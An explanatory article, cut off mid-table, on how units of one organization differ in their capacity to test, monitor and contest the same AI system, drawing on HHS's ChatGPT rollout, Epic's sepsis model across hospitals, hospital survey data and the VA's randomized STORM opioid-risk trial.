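# Uneven oversight capacity across the units of one organization deploying the same AI

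## One AI system, many units: what oversight capacity is and why it differs

Uneven oversight capacity occurs when the units of a large organization run the same AI system but differ in how well they can test it, monitor it and challenge its output. Hospital groups, armed forces and multinational firms are typical settings, because a head office often buys or builds software for all units at once. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used AI in 2025. Other things equal, hospitals in a multi-hospital system were about 13 percentage points more likely to use it than independent ones. These figures don't measure how well the hospitals check the AI they have adopted.

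In 2025, for example, the deputy secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Jim O'Neill, told staff by email that ChatGPT was available to "everyone in the Department effective immediately", according to 404 Media's *HHS Asks All Employees to Start Using ChatGPT*. The same chatbot thus reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical therapies, the Indian Health Service, which treats patients, and the Administration for Children and Families at the same time. These divisions did not all start from the same position, since O'Neill's email mentioned that the FDA and the Administration for Children and Families had already benefited from earlier deployments. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* describes the department's divisions as having worked under "federated governance", with duplicated resources and little sharing between them. A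 department-wide board of senior leaders now coordinates AI policy and expects to meet at least twice a year. The department's inspector general has since announced an *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The rollout is evidence that the units differed, but neither the email nor the strategy records any harm from that difference.

### Terms

A unit is a part of an organization that uses the AI in its own work, such as the Indian Health Service inside HHS, a navy inside an armed force, or the Irish subsidiary of an American firm. Oversight capacity is a unit's ability to evaluate, monitor and contest an AI system, including the staff, data, time and authority this takes.

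Evaluating a system means testing, before or during use, how well it works on the unit's own cases. A hospital does this when it runs a scan-reading tool on last year's scans and compares the results with the final diagnoses. This test is also a local validation, because it uses the hospital's own data instead of the vendor's or another hospital's. Monitoring means detecting errors and changes in performance while the system is in use, as when a senior radiologist rereads a sample of the tool's results every week. Contesting means challenging, overriding or stopping the system with a real chance of changing the outcome. A nurse cannot contest the tool in this sense if clicking "disagree" on a screen changes nothing.

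These parts stay close to the definition that Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, developed from a 2025 seminar across computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They describe human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce risk, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. In their account, to intervene, people must understand the system well enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They also divide oversight among several roles. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one patient's AI-written report, a system designer might watch for drift (a gradual change in accuracy) across many patients, and a compliance officer might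 order retraining. A small clinic may have a radiologist but nobody to watch for drift.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking. One way to measure it is to count the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. For example, a case would count if a pathologist correctly called a sample benign, then changed the report after the software labeled it malignant. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, takes this measure from an earlier review.

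A deployment gate bars a unit from using a system, or one of its functions, until the unit meets stated oversight conditions. A hospital group might keep a triage tool switched off at each site until that site has completed a local validation. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review, identifies local validation before activation as a recurring recommendation in its field, along with explicit criteria for restricting or suspending a tool later. It presents these as propositions drawn from the literature, not as a validated checklist. HHS plans similar conditions for its "high-impact" uses of AI, with testing before deployment, independent review and safe termination of uses that do not comply. But these conditions attach to the use of AI, and under such a rule the department could approve a tool for all its divisions without checking whether each one can monitor it.

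Shared oversight is evaluation, monitoring or review that a central team or a stronger unit carries out for weaker ones. The common testbeds that HHS plans for all its divisions would be an example. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes another, a service that tracked incoming data, AI predictions and agreement between people and AI across two clinical sites. The service ran only in simulation, with four readers per site, so its effect on live care is unknown.

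### Why capacity differs inside one organization

Units differ most visibly in their specialist staff. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German federal, state and municipal agencies. The officials reported that digital skills were generally low outside the "digital" units. Workloads in the same offices were often very high, and employees saw extra duties, such as watching over imperfect tools or devising ways to test a model, as burdens. Six interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the officials described differences between departments of the same agency, which surveys of whole organizations would miss.

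Staff also need cases to work on. Brown and Davis (2025), in *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, reviewed 26 studies and found that half reported a lack of data and analytic resources as a limitation. They point out that a single rural site sees few patients and may lack the means to adapt a model from elsewhere or maintain it. Their review covers rural care in general, including hospitals with no parent organization to lend them analysts.

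A unit that receives few outputs has trouble detecting when a tool gets worse, even if its staff are diligent. Suppose a clinic receives 200 outputs a month from a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, and its staff find every error. They should expect four errors a month, or eight if the error rate doubles. But at the old rate, chance alone would produce eight or more errors in about one month out of twenty, so one bad month proves little. A hospital with 10,000 outputs a month would expect 200 errors before the change and 400 after it. Its staff could hardly miss that difference, since the typical random variation would be only about 14 errors.

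Workload can determine whether staff check an AI system's outputs at all. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staffing cuts because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would let AI agents run without a person only with minimal privileges and strong network safeguards. At the same event an adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop, and the Library of Congress described a dedicated "AI ops" role that supports staff who build AI tools. These agencies have separate budgets, so the contrast only suggests how staffing might make oversight differ between units of a single department. *Stuck on Suggestions* summarizes experiments on time pressure, some of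 which found that people relied more on automation and others that they relied on it less. It is therefore safer to claim only that an overloaded unit checks fewer outputs. Whether its staff also trust the outputs they do check more readily seems to depend on the task.

A unit can have analysts, data and time and still lack the authority to say no. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, describe authority as a two-way route. A warning has to reach someone who can change something, and the resulting decision has to get back to the people who must carry it out. They scored the route by the lowest of four component scores instead of the average, reasoning that good work at one point cannot make up for a break at another. The idea is useful, but the scores come from 120 answers by a language model playing roles at a lender, so they don't show how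 often real organizations fail this way.

Schmitz and colleagues found that in the German agencies, the officers responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility held considerable authority, including the power to veto projects. Project teams consulted them when something changed, such as a new project or a new kind of data, but generally did not treat oversight as continuing after approval. The employees who used the tools every day were short of time and skills. An organization arranged like this can stop a system before launch more easily than it can notice and correct a fault a year later.

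Law explains part of the pattern. The same interviews indicated that well-established oversight generally existed only where a statute required it, and only one of the six officials knew of an AI-specific body with formal authority in their organization. Units of a multinational firm can also fall under different statutes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, so a firm may have to staff that oversight for its European subsidiary while no equivalent rule covers the same software elsewhere.

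### Differences between units at one broadcaster

Several of these causes appear together in *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (Moe, Berntzen and colleagues, November 2026), a case study of TV 2, a Norwegian media company with about 1,000 employees. The company was adopting generative AI in the middle of an "agile transformation", a reorganization into small teams that make many of their own decisions. The researchers interviewed 17 people in early 2026 and used an internal survey from October 2025 with 260 responses.

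AI use differed widely between two editorial units. In Editorial A, 91.7% of respondents used AI and 55.6% used it daily. In Editorial B, 58.8% used it and 17.6% used it daily. Among users, 63.6% in Editorial A and 20% in Editorial B reported high value from it. Only 17 people responded from Editorial B, so the 20% represents two of ten users. Moe and colleagues report that the difference was attributed to content type and work culture.

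The interviews offer more direct evidence about oversight. General guidelines existed, but employees in different units interpreted them differently, and teams chose their own tools. Editorial staff worried about credibility, technology teams about productivity, and operations staff about reliability, which made it harder to agree on a common approach. One software team wrote its own AI rules but became divided after a production fault linked to AI-generated code. A skeptical developer began to scrutinize an enthusiastic colleague's work, while other developers grew reluctant to review code they suspected AI had written, which weakened part of the team's monitoring just after the fault had shown the need for it.

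Moe and colleagues, however, measured adoption and maturity, not harm. By maturity they mean roughly how far a unit has got in using and understanding AI. In oversight, a maturity level is a grade for how developed an organization's or unit's AI oversight is, and a unit can be advanced in one sense and not the other. Editorial A's survey results would look the same whether it checked its AI-assisted work closely or hardly at all. The analysis is descriptive and makes no causal claims, so it supports only the conclusion that units of one company differ.

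### What an average conceals

An invented example shows why these differences matter to the whole organization. Units A, B and C use the same AI system, and each receives 10,000 outputs a month, of which 2%, or 200, are seriously wrong. The units differ only in the share of these errors that their staff catch before anyone acts on them. The number of errors missed is the number of outputs times the error rate times the share not caught.

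| Unit (invented) | Serious errors a month | Share caught | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 90% | 180 | 20 |
| B | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| C | 200 | 20% | 40 | 160 |
| All three | 600 | 57% | 340 | 260 |

A head office that looks only at the bottom row will see that the organization catches a little over half of its errors, but will miss that unit C accounts for 62% of the uncaught ones, eight times as many as unit A. Perfect checking at A would remove only 20 uncaught errors a month, so far more depends on whether the organization withholds the system from C, lends C reviewers or leaves things as they are. Some uncaught errors will cause no harm, but these figures don't measure how many.

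Experiments suggest that gaps in catch rates can be wide, at least on some tasks. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes work by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists read 40 mammogram cases, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly without the wrong suggestions and 19.8% with them, while very experienced readers went from 82.3% to 45.5%. The gap between the two groups thus grew from less than 3 percentage points to about 26. Errors were much less common in an experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where the general public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 3.9%. Neither experiment compared units of one organization, but the results make it unsafe to assume that one catch rate holds for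 every group of users.

Noticing an error is also only part of catching it. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in AI ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts flagged 44% of the planted mistakes but revised their own ratings in only 21% of those cases, barely more than the 17% when the AI rating was correct. A unit that counts flags as catches could therefore overstate how well its oversight works.

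The invented example assumes that the system is wrong equally often everywhere, which may not hold in real cases. Brown and Davis cite research in which widely used models for detecting sepsis and predicting readmission performed differently across facilities of the same health system. Error rates can also vary with the patients a unit treats. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, includes an emergency triage system that was accurate for 78.5% of adults and 67.1% of children, so a children's ward could expect more errors from it than an adult ward.

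If unit C's error rate were 4% instead of 2%, it would let through 320 errors a month, or 76% of a new total of 420. At 1%, it would let through 80, or 44% of 180. There is some reason to expect the higher rate, since Brown and Davis expect models built on urban patients to do worse at rural sites, which are also likely to be short of analysts. Unit C would need a local validation to find its actual rate, but it has the least capacity of any unit to run one.

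## A sepsis alarm that performs differently from hospital to hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used AI system, makes more errors at some hospitals than at others. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 and a rebuilt version 2 in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that by August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1. The organizations using version 2 averaged nearly eight hospitals each, so one decision to adopt it can affect many sites with different patients and staff.

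### How a score becomes an alert

The model uses data already in a patient's record. The inputs to version 2 include age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medications and procedures (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Every 15 minutes, it scores each patient from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When the score reaches a threshold, an alert prompts clinicians to consider treatment.

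Each health system chooses its own threshold after local validation, though Epic recommended 25 for a first evaluation of version 2 (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*). One way to validate a threshold is to run the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians, and check later which patients developed sepsis. Staff can then see how many cases each possible threshold would have caught and how many false alerts it would have caused. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) call a silent run the minimum before clinical use. A health system can also retrain version 2 on its own past patients, for which Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters (emergency visits or hospital stays).

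Three measures describe how the model performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of encounters with sepsis in which the model alerts beforehand. Specificity is the share of encounters without sepsis in which it does not alert. Positive predictive value is the share of encounters with an alert in which sepsis follows, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is. Suppose the model has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% at a hospital with 10,000 encounters. If 5% of the encounters involve sepsis, the model flags 300 of the 500 sepsis cases and 950 encounters without sepsis, so its positive predictive value is 24%. If only 1% involve sepsis, it flags 60 of the 100 cases and 990 encounters without sepsis, and the value drops to 6%.

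The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on an alert threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Two sites can have the same AUROC even though their alerts are correct at quite different rates. Patel and colleagues compare two tests of version 1 at the University of Michigan, both with a threshold of 6. The AUROC was 0.63 in the first and 0.62 in the second, but the positive predictive value was 12% in the first and 8% in the second, where sepsis was less common.

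### Version 1 in nine networked hospitals

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), a research letter, is the study closest to the situation of one organization with many units. It examined version 1 of Epic's sepsis model in nine networked hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital from the researchers. The AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Even the highest figure was below the range of 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported from three sites of its own.

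The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is hard to tell apart from the other problems of very sick people. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rates, about 12% each, had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56, while the two that reached 0.72 had rates of 4.0% and 4.8%. The pattern was loose in between, where a hospital with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70 and one with 6.5% had only 0.60. Nine hospitals are also too few to show which of the three traits matters most, because the traits tend to occur together.

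The two hospitals where the model did worst accounted for 41% of all encounters. A head office that tested version 1 only at one of the better sites would therefore have overestimated how well it worked for a large share of its patients. The researchers compared the model's accuracy, not the hospitals' oversight, and the results don't show whether any patient was harmed.

### Version 2 in four health systems

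Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. These are four separate organizations, so the differences between them are not differences between units of one organization. Michigan and OHSU each contributed one large academic center that treats complex cases. Emory pooled six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed one large safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Each organization had retrained the model on its own past patients before switching it on.

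Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold that would give 60% sensitivity at each site. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

The table shows what this means for 10,000 encounters at each site. At Michigan, 4.1% of encounters involved sepsis, so there would be 410 cases. The model would flag 60% of them, or 246. It would also wrongly flag 17% of the 9,590 encounters without sepsis, or about 1,630.

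| Site | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 246 | 1,630 |
| OHSU | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 384 | 1,123 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 210 | 579 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 108 | 393 |

Michigan's clinicians would face about four times as many false alerts as MetroHealth's to catch the same share of cases. They would look at seven to eight flagged patients for each one who developed sepsis, compared with four to five at MetroHealth. The model would still miss 164 cases at Michigan and 72 at MetroHealth.

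The table understates the work of evaluating alerts because it counts each encounter once, while the model rescores patients every 15 minutes and can set off many alerts for one patient. The median patient had 93 scores at Michigan and 11 at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. By that measure, staff would have had to evaluate 35 alerts per sepsis case at Michigan and 21 at MetroHealth.

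Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours. This reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate, and it can hide useful ones. In a separate test of version 2 at Tufts Medicine, a system of three hospitals near Boston, Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert. The AUROC for individual scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones closer to the onset of sepsis.

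The table also omits some patients with sepsis. Version 2 gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the laboratory hasn't yet returned a complete blood count, a routine test. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no result. These cases made up 30.1% of sepsis encounters at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Health systems differ in how quickly they can draw and run the test, so the model's coverage depends partly on a hospital's laboratory and workflow. A local team could find this gap and perhaps narrow it, but an AUROC from another site wouldn't reveal it.

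These figures show differences in accuracy and workload, but not in harm. Wong and colleagues didn't measure deaths or other outcomes, and a doctor may recognize sepsis when the model misses it. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked the Epic model to a possible improvement in outcomes. In that before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff newly alert to sepsis may have recorded milder cases, which would make survival look better.

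### One threshold for every hospital

Using one threshold at every hospital would protect patients better at some hospitals than at others and give staff unequal workloads, though a head office might prefer it because it is easier to explain and maintain. Suppose the head office chose 35, which gave 60% sensitivity at MetroHealth. A hospital like Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer at 35. If the head office chose 14 instead, a hospital like MetroHealth would catch more than 60%, but its staff would have more false alerts to handle.

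The four sites are an imperfect test of this idea because each had retrained its own copy of the model. A score of 35 may not mean quite the same thing at Michigan and MetroHealth, and some of the spread from 14 to 37 may come from the retraining.

The Tufts test avoids this problem because all three hospitals ran the same copy of the model without retraining it. At Epic's suggested threshold of 25, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases and produced about six false alerts for each true one. Tuttle and colleagues compared age groups, not hospitals, but their results show how one threshold affects different patients. Among patients under 34, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 0.8% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 32%. That is about 80 false alerts per 10,000 hospitalizations in the younger group and 3,000 in the older one.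 A hospital with mostly elderly patients could easily have more alerts than its nurses can answer, while at a hospital with many young adults, the model would produce few alerts and miss most sepsis cases among its younger patients.

Even a threshold that suits a whole hospital may not suit each part of it. Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters, but 18 for patients admitted through the emergency department. At 18, the model would still have flagged 36% of those patients, and only about one in five of those flagged developed sepsis.

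### Weak oversight and high error rates can occur in different places

Version 1 of the model did worst where patients were sickest, and version 2 did worse at the two academic centers than at Emory and MetroHealth. Neither result fits the expectation that the model would do worst at small hospitals with few analysts. The 2023 letter suggested that models of this kind may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients.

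A likely reason, according to Wong and colleagues, is that patients who arrive with sepsis are easier to identify than those who develop it during a long stay, when they already have abnormal test results for other reasons. Sepsis began in the emergency department in 72% of cases at Emory and 60% at MetroHealth, but only 39% at Michigan and 44% at OHSU. This goes against the invented example of units A, B and C, where the unit with the weakest oversight seemed likely to have the higher error rate as well.

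Michigan had the lowest AUROC of the four, but it has also shown that it can monitor the model and stop it. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the university paused the sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The counts support the nurses' complaint about volume, but the researchers did not check how many of the alerts were correct.

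A hospital's oversight and the model's error rate there have to be considered together. Suppose staff at a hospital like Michigan recognize 80% of false alerts before acting on them. Of the 1,630 false alerts in the table, the other 326 would lead to unnecessary tests or treatment. If a hospital with MetroHealth's patients had weaker oversight and recognized only 20% of its 393 false alerts, 314 would, nearly as many. These percentages are invented, because none of these studies measured how often staff at each site recognized a false alert. But a head office that ranked its hospitals only by oversight capacity could still rank their risk wrongly.

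Mass General Brigham is a single organization with two academic centers, five community hospitals and two critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote. Its central team trained one copy of version 2 on about 250,000 encounters from the whole system, then ran it silently for almost six months in 2024 before deciding whether to use it. This shared oversight gave the small hospitals a test they would have struggled to run alone. Measured by AUROC, the model worked about equally well at all three types of hospital. Dutta and colleagues report 0.88 at the academic centers, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the critical access hospitals.

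However, sepsis occurred in only 0.9% of encounters at the critical access hospitals, compared with 3.9% at the academic centers. Positive predictive value, summarized across all thresholds, was 0.12 at the critical access hospitals and 0.25 at the academic centers. An alert at a small hospital was therefore more likely to be false, even though the model ranked patients there just as well. Because the two critical access hospitals had only 102 sepsis cases combined, the true value there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.18.

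The small number of encounters also limits such a hospital's ability to retrain the model itself. Epic recommends 35,000 encounters for retraining, and Michigan recorded almost that many in four months. At the rate seen in the test, the two critical access hospitals together would need about 17 months, and one alone would need nearly three years if the two were equally busy.

### Which hospitals validate locally

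The American Hospital Association's surveys of every US hospital give some idea of how many test their predictive models on local data. The surveys cover predictive models of all kinds, and the most common use is predicting risks for inpatients, including sepsis. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that in the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals that used such models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning differences in error between groups of patients. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias in 2024.

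The gaps of 21 and 30 percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 figures overstate the one-year change, because the 2024 figures include every hospital that had tested at least a few of its models, while the 2023 figures match the share that had tested all or most of them. In directly comparable figures from Chang and colleagues, the share of hospitals that tested all or most models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that tested any models hardly changed, going from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same rise for all or most models. Hospitals that already did some testing thus extended it to more of their models, but few hospitals began testing for the first time.

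These averages combine rates that vary widely by type of hospital. The next table gives the share of AI-using hospitals in 2024 that evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy and bias, and the share that evaluated or monitored them after launch.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
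| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Testing differs most between system members and independent hospitals, and the gap in accuracy testing is growing. In 2023, 66% of system members and 44% of independent hospitals tested all or most models for accuracy. A year later, the figures were 76% and 41%. Testing also differs by record vendor. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used the market leader, which Richwine and colleagues identify as Epic, tested for accuracy, against 52% of the rest. These are simple comparisons, and the groups overlap, so they can't show how much of a gap comes from size, money or membership itself.

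Money and expertise probably affect whether hospitals test their models. McDill reports that better-funded hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Paige Nong, who led the analysis of the 2023 survey, warned that hospitals with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. Nong's team also suggested that some hospitals skip testing because they underestimate the potential harm or believe nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

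The surveys are limited evidence about oversight. They compare hospitals across the country, not the units of one organization, and rely on hospitals' own reports, usually from the chief information officer. In 2024, 15% of AI-using hospitals said they didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether anyone had tested them for bias. Only about half of the hospitals replied, and Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't were more often small, rural and outside any system. Both research teams weighted the answers to correct for this, but weighting can't show whether the small hospitals that didn't reply also test less than the small hospitals that did. The answers also don't show how good the tests were, which a maturity level for hospitals would have to take into account.

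The wording of the question is an even bigger problem for large organizations. Hospitals report what share of their models have been evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". If a head office tests a model once on pooled data, each of its hospitals can truthfully count that model as evaluated, including one that contributed hardly any patients. The 76% for system members may therefore include many hospitals where nobody has looked at the local results. At Mass General Brigham, the critical access hospitals supplied less than 6% of the encounters in the test. If the central team had reported only the system-wide figures, those hospitals could still have counted the model as evaluated without learning that their alerts were more likely to be false.

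## A randomized trial of oversight: opioid risk scores in 140 veterans' medical centers

The sepsis studies compared hospitals as they were, so they couldn't show whether different oversight rules would have changed anything. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which provides health care to US veterans, tested this from 2018 to 2020 by randomly varying the rules among all 140 of its medical centers. Every center had the same predictive model, STORM (Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation).

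### STORM and the 2018 order

Opioids are strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses. STORM estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within the next year. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019), it recalculates each patient's risk every night from the demographic data, prescriptions, earlier overdoses or suicide-related events, mental health and substance use disorders, and other illnesses in their medical records. Clinicians see the result on a dashboard as a percentage and as one of four levels, from low to very high. The dashboard also lists the patient's risk factors, the precautions already taken and any upcoming appointments.

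In 2017, STORM was available at every facility but no policy required its use, according to PEPReC, the VHA research center that evaluated the program. In March 2018, the VHA ordered each center to set up teams from several specialties and review every patient at "very high" risk. That level began at a predicted risk of 16.56%, which covered the top 1% of patients nationally (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2022, *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*). The team had to review the patient's risk, prescriptions and existing precautions and document the review in the medical record. It might then refer the patient to a pain specialist or prescribe naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses.

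A case review is partly a check on the model, because the team judges the patient's risk for itself. But it doesn't fully evaluate STORM, because a team that sees only the patients the model flags won't find the ones it missed. Strombotne and colleagues describe the algorithm as previously validated. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, a critique of STORM and a commercial rival, notes that few such tools have been validated. The trial measured whether centers did the reviews and what happened to their patients, but did not test how often STORM was right.

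### Two experiments in the same centers

One experiment varied whether the order to review patients included a warning. The national office told half of the centers that any center with fewer than 97% of its reviews done after six months would have to write an action plan and accept extra oversight and outside coaching. The other centers received the same order without the warning. A center that fell short would keep STORM under either version, so neither set up a deployment gate.

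The other experiment varied when centers had to start reviewing more patients. At first, every center had to review only the top 1% of patients by risk. On February 12, 2019, the VHA lowered the cutoff for "very high" risk to 6.09% at a randomly chosen half of the centers, which extended the reviews to the top 5%. The remaining centers followed on August 13. The plan was to make the change without telling the centers, so that more patients would appear at the highest risk level on the dashboard.

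In this stepped-wedge design, every center starts in the control group and moves to the treatment group on a randomly assigned date. Researchers can compare each center's results before and after the change, and can also compare them with results from centers that have not yet changed. They need the comparison between centers because prescribing and death rates may change over two years for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

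### The threat of central scrutiny

Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, calculated the share of required reviews that each center completed between July and September 2018. They also surveyed the person responsible for the reviews at each center, and had both survey answers and completion rates for 89 of the 140 centers. The median center completed 71% of its reviews, and the middle half of centers ranged from 48% to 95%. About a quarter of the centers therefore reviewed fewer than half of the patients they were supposed to, although all had the same software and instruction. The unreviewed patients missed a safeguard, but the study did not follow them to see whether any came to harm.

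The threat did not raise completion. Centers that received it completed 71% of their reviews, compared with 78% at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, 30% of the centers without the threat (13 centers) reached the 97% target, compared with 11% of those with it (5 centers). If the threat had no effect, a gap this large would occur in only about one in 25 trials.

For most centers, reaching the 97% target meant reviewing every patient. The median center had 18 patients to review, so missing one would leave it at 94%. A center needed at least 34 patients to miss one and still reach 97%, and about three quarters of the centers had 28 or fewer. The threat therefore gave a center that doubted it could review everyone little reason to improve from 70% to 90%.

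Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, examined what happened to patients at all 140 centers. They found no relationship between the threat and either deaths or opioid-related serious adverse events, such as overdoses. They also found that patients were significantly more likely to receive a review at centers that had not been sent the threat. Their study covers the 51 centers missing from the survey analysis, but it does not independently confirm the survey because both come from the same trial.

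Of the two studies, only Rogal and colleagues' survey measured the effect of the warning alone. Its completion figures end in September 2018, and Chinman and colleagues report that the national office didn't begin contacting centers below the target until mid-December. Minegishi and colleagues included patients with prescriptions up to November 2019, almost 11 months after the calls began, so their results reflect the combined effect of the warning and whatever scrutiny and coaching followed.

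Rogal and colleagues offer several explanations. Six months may have been too short for any center to organize the work, and the two versions of the order may have been too similar. Some of the VHA's regional managers, who sit between the national office and the centers, also imposed action plans and oversight on every center in their region. Any of these could have hidden a benefit from the threat, but none explains why the threatened centers did worse. Rogal and colleagues suggest that a possible penalty may have motivated staff less than a reward would have, though they also allow that the result may be due to chance.

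The survey could easily have missed a gain of five percentage points. Chinman and colleagues calculated beforehand that with 90 centers and a completion rate of 70% without the threat, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 11.6 points. But a hidden gain seems unlikely, since Minegishi and colleagues found a significant difference in the opposite direction.

The result may also reflect who was making the threat. Between 2010 and 2024, the US Congress's auditing agency made more than 200 recommendations for the VHA's parent department to improve its oversight of veterans' health care (GAO, 2024). Local managers may have doubted that the national office would follow through. A head office with a stronger record might get a different response, but a trial in one organization can't settle that.

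### The order to review more patients

Centers did respond to the order itself. Strombotne and colleagues studied 44,042 patients whose risk scores fell between the top 1% and the top 5%, leaving out the top 1% because they were due a review throughout the trial. The 32,197 patients in the control group entered this range while their center still had the higher cutoff, and the other 11,845 entered after their center had switched to the lower one. The researchers followed each patient for up to 127 days.

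In the control group, 4.2% of patients received a review, compared with 29.8% under the wider order. The table gives the main results. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less likely under the wider order. The adjusted ratios account for the month, medical center and patient characteristics. When the 95% interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

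| Outcome | Control group | Wider order | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
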